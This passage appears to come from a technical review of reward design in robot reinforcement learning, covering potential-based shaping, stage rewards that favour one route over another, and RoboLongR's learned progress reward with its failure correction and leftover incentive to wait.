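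Shaping removes the incentive to wait, but it also removes the lasting reward for partial progress. Consider an arm that reaches stage 1 on its first step and stage 2 on its second, then waits forever. The added rewards come to

0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8² × (−2) = 0,

the same as for an arm that never moves. Under the semi-sparse reward, the first arm would earn 9 and the second nothing. So with shaping, an algorithm that compares only the total discounted returns of whole attempts can't tell a near miss from doing nothing.

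Shaping can still speed up learning, because the agent receives the 0.8 for its first sub-goal immediately, before it has learned about the later penalties. Shaping sped up learning in the laser game and in Okudo and Yamada's navigation tasks, both described earlier, although too large a potential made learning worse in one of the navigation tasks. The penalties are much smaller when γ is closer to 1. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives −0.02 for staying at stage 2 and 0.98 for moving there from stage 1.

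Lee, Hong and Agrawal describe this approach, which preserves the best policy, as the established way to use such hints in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*. Zhai and colleagues object that a suitable potential is generally hard to find, and that people often train a neural network to approximate one. This objection is weaker for stage indicators, because the potential is the stage number and needs no extra training.

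### When an easier route skips a stage

A list of stages describes one way of doing a task, and the agent may find an easier way. For example, a robot can kick open some single-door cabinets. Mu and colleagues left these cabinets out, so their results do not show how a stage reward would have worked on them.

DrS would have rewarded a kick. Under its implication rule, the robot would go straight from stage 0 to stage 2. But it would miss the stage 1 rewards along the way, and losing these can outweigh the benefit of finishing sooner.

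Suppose that kicking completes the task at step 10, while the other route reaches the handle at step 5 and completes the task at step 20. Suppose also that success keeps paying and that the door comes to rest as soon as it is open. With γ = 0.8, the two routes are worth:

| Reward | Kick | Grasp and pull |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Semi-sparse | 2.01 | 2.19 |

The sparse reward strongly favours the kick, but the stage reward slightly favours the route that takes twice as long. If grasping had come first in a StructRL list of sub-goals, the kick would have missed both sub-goal rewards and earned only the reward of 2 for final success.

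Whether grasping is the wrong behaviour depends on the purpose. Kicking the door open may damage the cabinet, so the robot's owner might prefer a grasp. But the grasp stage is an unreliable way to express that preference, because slightly different timings would make the kick earn more reward again. If the grasp matters, it belongs in the success test. If only the open door matters, the designer could drop the grasp stage or use it as a potential, which would leave the kick as the best policy.

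### Learned rewards that give failures high scores

A reward model that works from images can mistake a failure for progress. For example, a closed drawer looks the same whether or not the object is inside. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the reward model on steps in the wrong order and correcting it when the robot finds a failure that scores highly.

The model estimates progress between 0 and 1 from the task instruction and all the images so far. Its training data comes from successful demonstrations, which are cut into segments. Sometimes two neighbouring segments are swapped, so that, for example, a drawer opens, closes and only then receives its object. The model learns to give the usual scores up to the first misplaced segment and zero from there on. It has a memory, so it can use events that are no longer visible.

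In a test on 180 pairs of recordings, the model gave the correct order a higher average score than the altered order for 90% of them. ReWiND, the stage-free method that SARM also outperformed, did so for 55%. But the test altered the recordings by swapping segments, much as the training did, so it probably overstates how well the model would detect other mistakes.

The correction takes place while the robot practises:

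1. After each attempt, the program checks whether the task failed even though its score exceeded 0.65 at some point.
2. Three such failures in a row on the same task trigger a correction. Any other outcome resets the count.
3. The program updates the reward model once, lowering its scores for all three attempts towards zero.
4. The robot then continues practising with the new reward.

The correction minimises the average squared score, so a moment that scored 0.9 contributes nine times as much as one that scored 0.3. The program applies the correction only after updating the policy, so the reward stays fixed within each round of practice.

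Chen and colleagues tested the method on 18 simulated tasks that the reward model had not seen in its initial training. Average success was 31.8% with the full method, 28.4% without the correction and 24.3% without the altered demonstrations. Copying demonstrations alone gave 7.8%. A version that used the correction but learned to predict stages instead of training on altered demonstrations reached 20.1%. The correction therefore helps but can't make up for a poor reward. On four tasks with a real robot, the full method succeeded in 23 of 40 trials, compared with 10 for ReWiND.

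The correction is also imprecise. If the robot opens the drawer and puts the object inside but fails to close it, the update lowers the scores for all three steps, including the two it did well. Training on altered orders can similarly penalise a valid sequence that differs from the demonstration.

Under RoboLongR, the agent still has an incentive to wait. RoboLongR gives the progress score as the reward at every step, ends the episode at success and adds no final bonus, which is the first rule in the waiting example. With its γ of 0.99 and limit of 500 steps, staying at a score of 0.6 earns a discounted return of about 60, while finishing at once earns at most 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can favour long, unfinished attempts. The correction would not catch an attempt that stays at 0.6, because the threshold is 0.65.
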